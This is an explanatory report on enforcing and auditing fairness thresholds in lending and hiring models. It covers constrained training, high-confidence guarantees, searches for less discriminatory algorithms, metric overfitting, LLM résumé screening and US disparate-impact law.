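Khatti and colleagues keep the selection rate but replace the jump from 0 to 1 at the cutoff with a steep, smooth curve. Someone far below the cutoff counts as almost 0, someone far above it as almost 1, and someone near it as something in between. A steeper curve brings the smoothed rate closer to the real one.

They also prove a limit on the error. If the smoothed selection rates differ by at most 2 percentage points, and everyone's value is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, the real rates differ by at most 3 points. The covariance proxy has no such guarantee because distances from the cutoff have no upper limit.

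In the experiments, models trained with a gentle version of the sigmoid, a common S-shaped curve, fell well short of the impact ratio that the researchers had set. When the researchers made the curve 50 times steeper, the models matched that ratio almost exactly.

Khatti and colleagues' results on American incomes are mixed, although they conclude that their method keeps accuracy high. A model with an impact ratio of 0.80 was 81.4% accurate, compared with 84.6% for a model trained under a different fairness limit. With both limits, accuracy fell to 75.7%. About 24% of the people in these data earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time. The model trained under both limits met them but was no more accurate than that, so constrained training also needs a minimum level of performance.

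### When the constraint fails on new applicants

All these methods enforce the threshold on the training data. A model can meet the threshold there partly by luck, just as it can fit the outcomes partly by luck. In the Virginia experiment, the penalized model kept all five marital-status groups within the threshold during training but eventually exceeded it for divorced people in the test data.

Small groups need the widest margin for extra disparity on new data. For most types of model, the extra disparity that Agarwal and colleagues allow for is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group with 100 past applicants needs a margin about ten times as wide as a group with 10,000.

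*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this uncertainty during training. The user sets a limit on disparity and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%. The algorithm then follows four steps.

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass the test in step 3.
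3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the model's disparity, so that the true value would exceed the bound at most 5% of the time.
4. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise return "no solution found".

Suppose the lender trains a model that approves 70% of A and 60% of B, an impact ratio of 0.86. The left side of its linear condition is −4 points, below the limit of zero. If the second part of the data contains 200 people from each group, the margin of error is about 7 points and the upper bound is +3, so the algorithm returns no model. With 1,000 people from each group, the margin is 3.2 points and the upper bound is −0.8, so the algorithm returns the model. A model with a true ratio of exactly 0.80 would pass only about one time in twenty, however much data the lender had, so the lender has to aim for a higher ratio to pass reliably.

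Thomas and colleagues tested the method on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, using entrance-examination scores to predict whether a student's university grade average would exceed 3.0. They tried five fairness definitions, including disparate impact and equalized odds, and repeated the tests 250 times. Only their algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions. Fairlearn, which used the method of Agarwal and colleagues, and the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues each produced unfair models under at least one definition. The new algorithms needed a reasonable amount of data before they returned a model, but they lost little accuracy.

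This approach suits a legal requirement because the law protects the people the model will be used on, and they are not in the training data. Most training software always returns a model, so someone has to notice if it falls short and stop its release. With this approach, the software returns a model only if the evidence supports that it meets the requirement. The user also chooses the fairness definition but doesn't have to work out how to enforce it. Thomas testified in February 2020 to a US House task force on reducing AI bias in financial services, according to UMass' *AI Safety Research* page.

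"No solution found" can mean that no fair model exists or that the lender has too little data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* proves for a related method that if a suitable model exists, the chance of finding one approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. The guarantee's 5% limit on unfair models applies to all runs, including those that return nothing, so if the algorithm returned a model in only one run out of ten, up to half of the returned models could be unfair. A lender that reshuffled its data and tried again until a model passed would lose the guarantee.

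The search in step 2 has a similar problem. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) explains that testing many candidates on the same data makes the algorithm overestimate their chance of passing the final test. It then picks models that fail, so more runs end without a solution. The paper suggests using wider margins during the search.

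### When the applicants change

Even a careful test on held-out data is reliable only if future applicants resemble past ones. Suppose the lender approves 43% of the third band in both groups, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.80. An advertising campaign then brings in 200 more applicants from B, all in the lowest band. The lender refuses them under its existing rule, so B's selection rate falls from 62.9% to 52.4% and the impact ratio to 0.67.

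Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, rely on a weaker assumption, though it would not help in this case. Their method gives each person a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single prediction, and adjusts the sets until the gaps between groups are within a limit that a regulator might set. It doesn't require a new applicant's group to be known, but it assumes that the new applicants and the earlier test cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A campaign that changes who applies breaks that assumption. A lender should therefore repeat the held-out test on recent applicants at fixed intervals, and after any change in its marketing or products.

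### Reshuffling people within a group

A model trained by these methods can meet a threshold without using anyone's group at decision time, which seems to make results more equal without treating people differently. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines how such models do this. Without group membership as an input, a model has to favour traits that correlate with it, whether or not they matter for the decision.

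Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. Women in the data averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11, and women had longer hair. They trained a model with the covariance method, using experience and hair length as inputs. The model hired men and women at nearly equal rates by rewarding long hair. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have won under the old rule, while some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

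The effect also appeared in a dataset of about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The researchers added bias to the data by changing a quarter of the women's "admit" labels to "reject". The applicants' other information predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but the covariance method still turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections, including those of five women.

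The lender could produce the same result with postcodes. In the earlier example, 700 of B's applicants live in the West district and 300 in the East, and the numbers are reversed for A. A model that gave extra points to applicants from the West would raise B's overall selection rate, but it would also help the 300 applicants from A who live there and hurt the 300 from B who live in the East.

Lipton and colleagues prove that openly using a separate cutoff for each group is at least as accurate as any other way of reaching the same approval rates. Suppose a model approves 70% of group A and 56% of group B. The most accurate choice at those rates is to approve the 70% of A and the 56% of B who are most likely to repay. Any other choice with the same rates replaces an applicant with someone from the same group who is less likely to repay.

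On the admissions data, the covariance method could not raise the impact ratio above 0.776, short of 0.80. Separate cutoffs gave 0.783 with the same accuracy, and nearly 1.00 with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. On income data, the covariance method lowered the ratio from 0.31 to 0.29, while separate cutoffs reached 0.53 with the same accuracy.

The proof assumes that the lender knows every applicant's true probability of repaying. Real models only estimate it, which may explain why Agarwal and colleagues sometimes got fewer errors by retraining than by adjusting cutoffs. They also gave every method access to group membership at decision time, so their result is weak evidence about models that lack it. Separate cutoffs are simpler than constrained training where the law allows them, and anyone can see whom they help. If the law doesn't allow them, constrained training may be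 the only remaining option, but the developer should check who gained and lost within each group and remove inputs that have no plausible link to the outcome.

### Recent comparisons

Recent benchmarks do not show that constrained training is the best way to reduce disparity. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods that change the data, the training or the final decisions. Among the training methods, only the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues improved fairness consistently. It preserved accuracy well but reduced disparities less than the best-known alternatives, which change the data before training or the decisions afterwards. The study trained its models on synthetic data with noise added to protect privacy, so the ranking may differ for a lender that trains on its own records.

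Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm proven to solve the constrained problem for neural networks in general. In their Oklahoma test, one of the better methods cut the gap in selection rates on new data from about 20 percentage points to 12, but raised the error rate from 20.9% to 24.4%. It also greatly widened the gap in predictive values, which measure how often approvals and refusals prove correct. That gap was small in training but almost four times as large on new data.

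The reduction is a reasonable first choice for the lender, which has only a few conditions to meet and an ordinary scoring model. The lender should keep part of its data for a final test like that of Thomas and colleagues, and compare the result with that of simply moving its cutoffs.

### Language models that screen applicants

Employers increasingly use large language models to read résumés. Most employers cannot retrain the model they rent, so many rely on written instructions to it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses several such instructions in tests such as choosing 10 people to interview from more than 200 applications. One states that discrimination by race or gender is illegal. Another warns against favouring or penalising candidates because of race.

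An instruction to ignore applicants' race does not impose a fairness threshold, because a model that follows it could still select one racial group at less than 80% of another's rate.

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to a numerical requirement. It trains a résumé-scoring tool on deliberately gender-biased labels and measures the result with the four-fifths ratio. The ratio is a fair test in this case because the unbiased scores are balanced between men and women, so any gap must come from the biased labels or the model. An employer can't assume that unbiased scores for real applicants would be balanced in the same way.

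A language model may not meet a fairness threshold that its predecessor met. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave models pairs of résumés that were identical except for the names, and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. The size of the bias also depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general language models with a model built for hiring, and concluded that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair. Such a comparison can help an employer choose a system, but it covers only the versions tested.

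An employer without access to the language model's internals can still enforce a fairness threshold by training a small classifier on the model's ratings and applying the reduction to that classifier. The held-out test requires only the final decisions and each applicant's group, so it works for any system. The employer would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt.

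## Choose among models under the threshold

Developers can usually train more than one usable model. Changing the random seed, the method for filling in missing incomes, or the limit on disparity produces another model, and several of these may earn about the same profit. The lender's choice among them also determines which applicants get loans and how wide the gap between A and B will be.

### Equally accurate models

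When many models perform about equally well but decide differently about individuals and groups, computer scientists call it model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that it arises because models can distribute the same number of errors across people in many ways.

The lender's present model misjudges 580 of its 2,000 applicants. Two hypothetical models, X and Y, also misjudge 580, but not the same 580.

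| | Present model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved in A and B | 570, 390 | 520, 440 | 570, 440 |
| Defaulters approved in A and B | 130, 110 | 130, 110 | 130, 160 |
| Selection rates in A and B | 70%, 50% | 65%, 55% | 70%, 60% |
| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Profit | 480 | 480 | 430 |

Model X approves 50 more good borrowers in B and 50 fewer in A, so profit stays the same and the impact ratio is 0.85. Model Y is just as accurate, but half of its 100 extra loans in B go to people who default, so profit falls by 50. When a default costs more than a missed customer, equal accuracy does not show that an alternative would serve the business equally well.

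A developer who looks only at accuracy or profit has no reason to prefer X to the present model, and may end up with either by chance. Real models can vary this much. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained three common kinds of model thousands of times on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. But they used samples of only 3,000 people, and expect less variation at a lender with hundreds of thousands of records.

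### Two rules for choosing

Suppose the lender has four candidates: its present model and three retrained versions. None uses an applicant's group, and each applies one cutoff to everyone.

| Impact ratio | Profit | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (present model) | 480 | none |
| 0.79 | 478 | 0.4% |
| 0.81 | 474 | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 452 | 5.8% |

The lender could choose the most profitable model with an impact ratio of at least 0.80, which is the 0.81 model. Or it could choose the model with the smallest disparity among those within *x*% of the highest profit. That is the 0.79 model if *x* is 1, the 0.81 model if *x* is 2, and the 0.90 model if *x* is 6.

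The tolerance for lost profit is therefore a second threshold, and it can determine whether the lender meets the first. Companies often argue over the 0.80 threshold but leave the tolerance to whoever approves the model.

Each rule can lead to a poor choice. A lender that requires a ratio of 0.80 would accept a model earning 300 if no other candidate reached that ratio. If every candidate reached it, the lender would pass over a model with a ratio of 0.95 that earned 1 less than the best. A lender that uses only a profit tolerance limits how much profit it gives up, but it might accept a ratio of 0.50 if no model within the tolerance had a higher one. The tolerance rule is closer to the third step of a disparate-impact case, where a lender can lose even with a ratio above 0.80.

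The lender could combine the rules by discarding every model that falls below 0.80 or costs too much, then choosing the one with the smallest disparity from the rest. It would have to decide beforehand what to do if no model remained.

American law does not set a value for *x*. Hays and colleagues contrast two statements by the federal housing department. In 2020 it stressed that companies need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, but in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more.

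### The case for a duty to search

Under the usual reading of Title VII, the claimant has to find a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues think this makes little sense for models. An applicant who has been refused a job or a loan usually lacks the data, money and expertise to build a competing model. The developer tries many versions anyway and could compare their disparities as well as their accuracy.

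They argue that a company can hardly claim legal "necessity" for a model if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparity. They also find support in older cases. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices", and several other appeals courts agreed. In 1975 the Supreme Court moved the question of alternatives to a third step and put the burden of proof on the worker. When Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, it told courts to treat alternatives under the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision made such claims much harder to win.

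*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), a law-review article, proposes that a company defending a model in court should have to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before using its own. It also proposes new regulations that would require companies to search for such models and adopt them. The article covers employment, housing and credit, and acknowledges that no court had yet addressed such a duty. Since then, the federal credit regulation has lost its disparate-impact test, so the proposal now depends more on employment law, housing law and the states.

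The proposal relies on the strong factual claim that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one almost always exists. Black and colleagues do not promise a large improvement. A very accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help most, and a search may cost more than a company can bear. Critics worry most about this cost. Hays and colleagues quote a complaint from a financial-services blog that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed".

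### What counts as an alternative

A claimant who may use any data and any kind of model can nearly always produce a model that looks better than the defendant's. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove this by example in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* If no two applicants are identical, a rule can approve exactly those people in the lender's old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, but no lender could use it.

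No clear line separates this rule from an ordinary complex model that has memorised its training data, so Laufer and colleagues define an alternative by its expected future results. A court should be able to reasonably project that the alternative would be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller disparity. If the two models are of the same kind, measurements on representative data are enough. If a claimant proposes a huge neural network as an alternative to a lender's simple regression, the court would also have to consider whether the network was likely to work on new applicants.

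A lender may choose between two models that look equally good, then learn from a year of applications that the other model would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that only data from before the choice can show whether the lender did something wrong. Both the earlier and later data are useful for deciding which model the lender should use from now on.

They then test two excuses that a company might offer for not searching. One is that any reduction in disparity must reduce performance. For the lender, this would be true only at profits it has no hope of earning:

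1. A perfect model would approve all 700 repayers in A and all 600 in B, for a profit of 1,300. Its selection rates would be 10 points apart.
2. The cheapest way to close that gap would be to refuse 100 repayers in A, at a cost of 100. Approving 100 defaulters in B would cost 200.
3. A model with no disparity could therefore earn up to 1,200. Only a lender already earning more than that could say that equal selection rates must cost it money.

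The lender earns 480, so there is mathematically plenty of room for a better set of decisions. But the calculation assumes that someone can tell in advance who will repay. It doesn't show that a model could find those decisions from the information on file.

The other excuse is that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, even for a company that has full information about its applicants' probabilities. This means no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. But the difficulty comes from demanding an exact answer. With the same information, a company can efficiently get as close to the least discriminatory model as it likes. If the law ignored trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding an exact answer would matter little to a company that had come close enough. The company would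 still have to estimate the probabilities from limited data, whereas the proof assumes they are known.

### Finding a better model or proving there is none

A failed search usually proves little, because a better model may have been one more attempt away. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, offer a method that can settle the question for linear models, which add up weighted items from an applicant's file and approve everyone above a cutoff. The problem has this form:

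minimize the largest gap between groups in false-negative rates

subject to: overall false-negative rate ≤ the present model's

and: overall false-positive rate ≤ the present model's

Among applicants who would repay, the false-negative rate is the share the lender refuses. The two conditions represent the lender's business needs and are stricter than a test of equal accuracy. Model X passes because its overall rates match the current model's, and it also narrows the gap in false-negative rates from 16.4 percentage points to 1.0. Model Y fails because it raises the false-positive rate from 34.3% to 41.4%.

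If a training method that relies on smooth approximations finds nothing, an auditor cannot tell whether no better model exists or the approximation missed it. Gillis and colleagues count the actual decisions instead of approximating them, and search over all linear models that meet the conditions. Programs for this kind of problem rule out whole families of weights by proving that none can beat the best model found so far. When the program finishes, it returns either a model with a smaller gap or a proof that no linear model meeting the conditions has one. Any model it returns is fixed, so a refused applicant cannot win approval just by applying again, as could happen with a random mixture of models.

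The certificate covers only linear models, the inputs supplied and the data used. A decision tree or a better record of income might still help the lender. An exhaustive search can take too long on a large problem. Even so, a certificate gives a court something definite to examine, and the method detected less discriminatory models in tests on consumer-finance data.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead tests statistically whether the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that no alternative exists. To count as an alternative, a model must be at least as accurate for each group. Model X would fail this requirement because its accuracy in A drops from 74% to 69%. The requirement excludes models that narrow a gap by predicting less accurately for the better-off group, which the conditions of Gillis and colleagues allow.

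### When to stop retraining

Many companies use models too complicated for an exhaustive search, but they can retrain them with new random seeds and keep the best result. For an income prediction task, Laufer and colleagues trained 100 models on resampled data and picked the one with the smallest disparity. This reduced the gap in selection rates on new data by 1 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. Changing only the random seed reduced it by 0.6 points. They found no significant improvement on a much smaller credit data set, where the gap was already tiny.

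Hays and colleagues give developers a rule for deciding when to stop. The developer first sets the smallest expected reduction in disparity that would justify training one more model. After each model, the program calculates an upper limit on that expected reduction by multiplying two numbers:

- the largest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best one so far
- the most that the disparity could then fall

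If the developer assumes nothing about the models, the second number is the whole remaining gap, since a disparity cannot fall below zero. The first depends on how many models the developer has trained, *t*, and on the accepted risk of stopping too early, δ:

largest plausible chance = 1 − [(*t* − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

Suppose the lender's best model so far has selection rates 14 points apart, and the lender accepts a 5% risk of stopping too early.

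| Models trained | Largest plausible chance of a better one | Limit on the expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.14 points |

If the gap stayed at 14 points, the lender would have to train about 1,430 models to bring the limit down to 0.1 points. It would need about 660 if it assumed that, below some level of disparity, better models are at least as rare as worse ones, because that assumption halves the limit.

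The rule is cautious because the models trained so far may have been unusually poor. Before anyone sees the results, the 101st model has only about a 1% chance of beating the first 100, but the chance is higher if those 100 were poor. The rule guarantees with 95% probability that, when the search stops, the expected reduction from another model is below the developer's limit. This holds even if the developer checks the results after every model. On finite test data, the guarantee also assumes that the amount by which luck improves the best measured result does not shrink as the search continues.

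In the experiments, after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. The stopping rule generally ran for tens of models longer than it needed to, and did worse on the mortgage data. Renting the computing for about four million models would have cost around $165. A large lender's models would cost more, but these figures weaken the objection that a search has no natural end.

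The guarantee applies only to repeating the same training process. A company that has retrained a poor model 1,000 times may still find a much better one by, for example, adding data on rent payments. Hays and colleagues suggest moving on to other parts of development once more retraining is pointless under the rule. If a company stopped after five models, an outsider can also use the rule in reverse to infer how little the company was willing to spend to reduce the disparity.

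### Searches by outsiders

A claimant cannot retrain a model that the defendant keeps secret. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a few small models to estimate what a large one could achieve. The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the large model's size and the total amount of training data. The method has four steps.

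1. Train several small models on the sample, each with a different penalty on disparity.
2. Plot each model's prediction error against its gap in selection rates, and draw a curve through the best results.
3. Fit a formula with seven unknown constants to the curve. Some of the constants describe how the error shrinks as models and data sets grow.
4. Put the defendant's model size and amount of data into the formula to estimate the curve for models on that scale.

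If the defendant's model has a much wider gap than the curve gives for the same error, the claimant can argue that a better model was achievable. As few as seven small models could be enough to fit the formula.

So far, the evidence comes only from a synthetic dataset of 10,000 people. The formula matched the results reasonably well for models of different sizes, but Cen and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. They call the method conservative because the true curve must be at least as good as the best models anyone has trained. That reasoning is sound for the small models, but it does not protect a claimant whose formula becomes inaccurate when extended to a model thousands of times larger. The method may be more useful at an earlier stage, as Cen and colleagues suggest, to persuade a judge to order access to the defendant's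 data.

### What lenders do in practice

The best-known search was at Upstart, a company whose machine-learning model assesses borrowers for banks. In December 2020, Upstart and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would act as independent monitor. The monitor compared approvals using the impact ratio and prices using the standardized mean difference. Black and colleagues report that the monitor found models with less disparity that performed comparably to the original, even though its search covered only part of the development process.

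The monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still count as viable, which is the same dispute as the choice of *x*. At a tolerance of 1%, the hypothetical lender could reject the 0.81 model for losing too much accuracy, but at 2% it could not. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents the company's approach to finding alternatives. In general, adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first to make that prediction harder.

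For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations about fair-lending programmes at American financial institutions. The sample included no small institutions or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers' work too favourably. The study covers practice before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its credit rule in 2026.

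Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team, and formal testing was nearly universal, but the search for less discriminatory alternatives varied far more. Most lenders relied on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks. This method is weak when inputs overlap. If a lender removes an applicant's postcode but keeps the distance to the nearest branch, the model may recover most of the same information. One engineer called drop-one an "old school method" that no longer works. A few lenders instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the least discriminatory one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

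Lenders nearly always set this tolerance case by case, and the staff responsible for model performance often clashed with the fair-lending team. Some lenders measured performance by predicted losses, and others by how well the scores separated borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. A former regulator described several companies that allowed no drop in performance. Such a company would keep the hypothetical lender's 0.71 model because the 0.79 model earned 2 less out of 480. One vendor said that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept the same drop to reduce a disparity.

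Even when a search succeeded, business executives could reject the result and accept the legal risk. One engineer said that many institutions mainly wanted "a credible performance" of a search to show their regulator. Several interviewees wanted the regulator to set a number, which would have ended many of these arguments. But some of the most thorough searches came from companies that had used the lack of detailed rules to try newer methods.

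The interviewees said regular examinations by regulators drove this work much more than the risk of lawsuits did. One lawyer said the company would not review its models at all without the legal risk. If that is typical, many lenders may search less now that federal regulators have stopped looking for disparate impact.

### When the search overfits the fairness metric

The more candidate models the lender tests, the more likely it is that the selected model's good ratio is partly due to chance.

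Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, every version has a true impact ratio of 0.75, and the lender measures each one on 1,000 applicants from each group. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest of the 100 measured ratios would typically be about 0.82, and the lender would wrongly conclude that it had met its threshold. In practice, the lender would test all the versions on the same people, so the versions would share much of their measurement error, and the exaggeration would be smaller but would not disappear.

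*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) names the problem after p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until the result is statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental. In one experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained four kinds of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates in Boston mortgage data, using ten different splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, about 20 percentage points, roughly twice that of the others. On one split, however, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four models. A company that reported only that split could present its most discriminatory model as its fairest.

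The same paper shows that a model can pass a valid test in one place and fail in another. Logistic regression had a gap of 8.7 points when the researchers trained and tested it in one part of Boston, but 30.6 points in another part of the city.

Three safeguards address most of this.

1. Test the winner on fresh data. The lender should divide its records into three parts, one for training, one for choosing among candidates, and one that it uses only once, to measure the chosen model. If the model fails, trying the runner-up on the same final data would start the problem again. Where possible, the final data should come from a later period or another region.
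2. Fix the rule in advance. Besides the items in the test protocol, the lender should write down the tolerance for lost profit, the kinds of model it will try and when it will stop. Otherwise it can change the tolerance from 2% to 1% after seeing which model each value selects.
3. Keep a record of every candidate. A reader who sees only the winner cannot tell whether it was one of 3 models or one of 3,000. The record should show each candidate's profit and disparity, and why the lender rejected it.

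Black and colleagues recommend documenting all analyses and registering the fairness tests beforehand. They also want developers to give customers a simple tool for checking a model on the customers' own data.

A full record creates a risk for honest companies, because some rejected models will turn out to be less discriminatory than the chosen one. Laufer and colleagues searched among 100 random forests, a common type of model, using income data. The forest with the smallest gap on the selection data also had the smallest gap on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. On the small credit data set, this happened less than 2% of the time for every method. They warn against penalising a company merely because it considered and rejected a model that later proved better. Such penalties would give companies a reason to try fewer models or keep poorer records. It is fairer for a court to examine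 whether the company followed the rule it had written down.

Fresh data may also change which of the four candidates the lender should use. Suppose the 0.81 model approves 70% of group A and 56.7% of group B in a final test with 1,000 applicants from each. The 95% interval for its ratio would run from 0.76 to 0.87, so the result would be inconclusive under the test protocol. The lender would need about 30,000 applicants from each group to show that a model with a measured ratio of 0.81 has a true ratio above 0.80. The 0.90 model would pass with 1,000 from each group, since its interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.96, but choosing it would reduce profit by 5.8%.

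## Check whether group membership may be used

To compare its candidate models by their impact ratios, the lender had to use its applicants' group membership, either known or estimated. But American law restricts what a company may do with that information. Members of B may be able to sue for disparate impact if the lender leaves the gap alone, but members of A can sue for disparate treatment if it closes the gap by treating them worse because of their group.

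The risk of a disparate-treatment claim depends mainly on how close the group data come to the decision about an individual.

| Use of group data | When the data matter | Could two people with identical files get different decisions? | Exposure in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring results | during testing | no | low |
| Choosing among finished models | once, before use | no | fairly low, but disputed |
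| Constraining training | while the model learns its weights | no | moderate and unsettled |
| Setting a cutoff for each group | in every decision | yes | high, and forbidden in hiring |

Courts have said little about fairness constraints in training, so this ranking extends cases about written tests to models.

Some officials now object even to collecting data on group membership. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement that employers file annual reports on workforce demographics. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, quote the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying that the reports "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination". Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal and said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The proposal would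 not stop an employer from collecting the same data for its own use.

### The 1991 ban on separate cutoffs

In the 1980s, many public employment offices ranked job seekers on a federal aptitude test by percentile within their own racial group, so two people with the same raw score could get different results. Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The law bars employers from adjusting the scores of an employment-related test, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

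If the lender were hiring people instead of lending to them, the ban would rule out two of the lender's three ways of reaching 0.80 with its present scores. It could not approve 60 people from B's third band while refusing everyone in A's, and it could not level down by refusing 75 people in A. The ban has no exception for good motives. Courts have been more flexible about physical fitness. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees if the two standards were equally hard to meet. But that reasoning rests on physiological differences between the sexes, which are irrelevant to most models.

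The 1991 ban does not cover credit, but federal credit and housing laws forbid disparate treatment. A refused applicant from group A could therefore still challenge a lower cutoff for group B.

### *Ricci* and the "strong basis in evidence"

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captains' exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates, so the pass rate for each group was 0.59 times the white rate. On the lieutenants' exam, the ratio was 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued over that decision.

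The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, 5–4, in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that the city had discarded the promotion exam results because of race. That was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court accepted that pass-rate ratios so far below 0.80 were enough to begin a case, but it found no strong evidence that the city would have lost on either of the two later steps, business necessity and alternatives.

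Missing a threshold is therefore a weak justification for race-conscious action. The hypothetical lender's ratio of 0.714 would not have satisfied the Court, though a documented search for alternatives might have. If the lender had found Model X, which earned the same profit with a ratio of 0.85, it could argue that a claimant challenging the present model would probably win at the third step.

Timing also mattered to the Court, which said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. New Haven acted after candidates had studied for months and after it knew who had passed. A company faces less legal risk if it compares models on past records and chooses one before scoring any new applicants. If a disparity appears later, the company should change the model for future applicants without revising completed decisions.

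The 2023 university admissions ruling, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, concerned a more direct use of race. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had counted race in favour of some individual applicants, and the Court held that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and the civil-rights law for recipients of federal funds. The ruling does not interpret Title VII, but it makes it very hard for a public body to defend using race as a model input or setting a separate cutoff for each race. It settles much less about neutral rules chosen partly for their racial effects.

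### Whether race-aware design is disparate treatment

Three legal scholars have argued that the law gives developers more room than they often assume. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim objects to calling every race-conscious step affirmative action, because the label implies special treatment that needs a special justification. A developer has to choose the outcome, the data and the inputs, so no applicant can claim a right to a single correct model. If a developer discovers that its records undervalue group B and corrects them, the new model still applies one rule to everyone. Kim argues that this correction is not disparate treatment and therefore needs no special justification.

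Hellman argues more narrowly that the law may allow a model to use race to decide whether to rely on a piece of information that predicts well for one group and badly for another. This is riskier than Kim's case because the model has to know each applicant's race. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), accepts the label "affirmative action", which Kim rejects. He argues that a fairness constraint in training should survive both *Ricci* and the 1991 ban, partly because the Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers since 1979.

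An older case, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), supports Kim. Nassau County, New York, gave a 25-part police exam but scored only nine of the parts. That combination reduced the racial disparity and still predicted job performance. A federal appeals court found no disparate treatment because the county scored everyone the same way. But the county chose the nine parts after candidates had taken the test, and *Ricci* came ten years later, so an employer should not rely on *Hayden* alone.

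The opposing argument concerns the developer's purpose. Under the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a neutral policy is intentional discrimination if someone adopted it "because of" its harm to a group, not merely in spite of that harm. A developer who trains a model to reach an impact ratio of 0.80 wants to change the racial mix of the people selected. Model X refuses 50 creditworthy people in group A whom the present model would have approved. An opponent would say that they lost their loans because of their race, even though race was not an input to the model.

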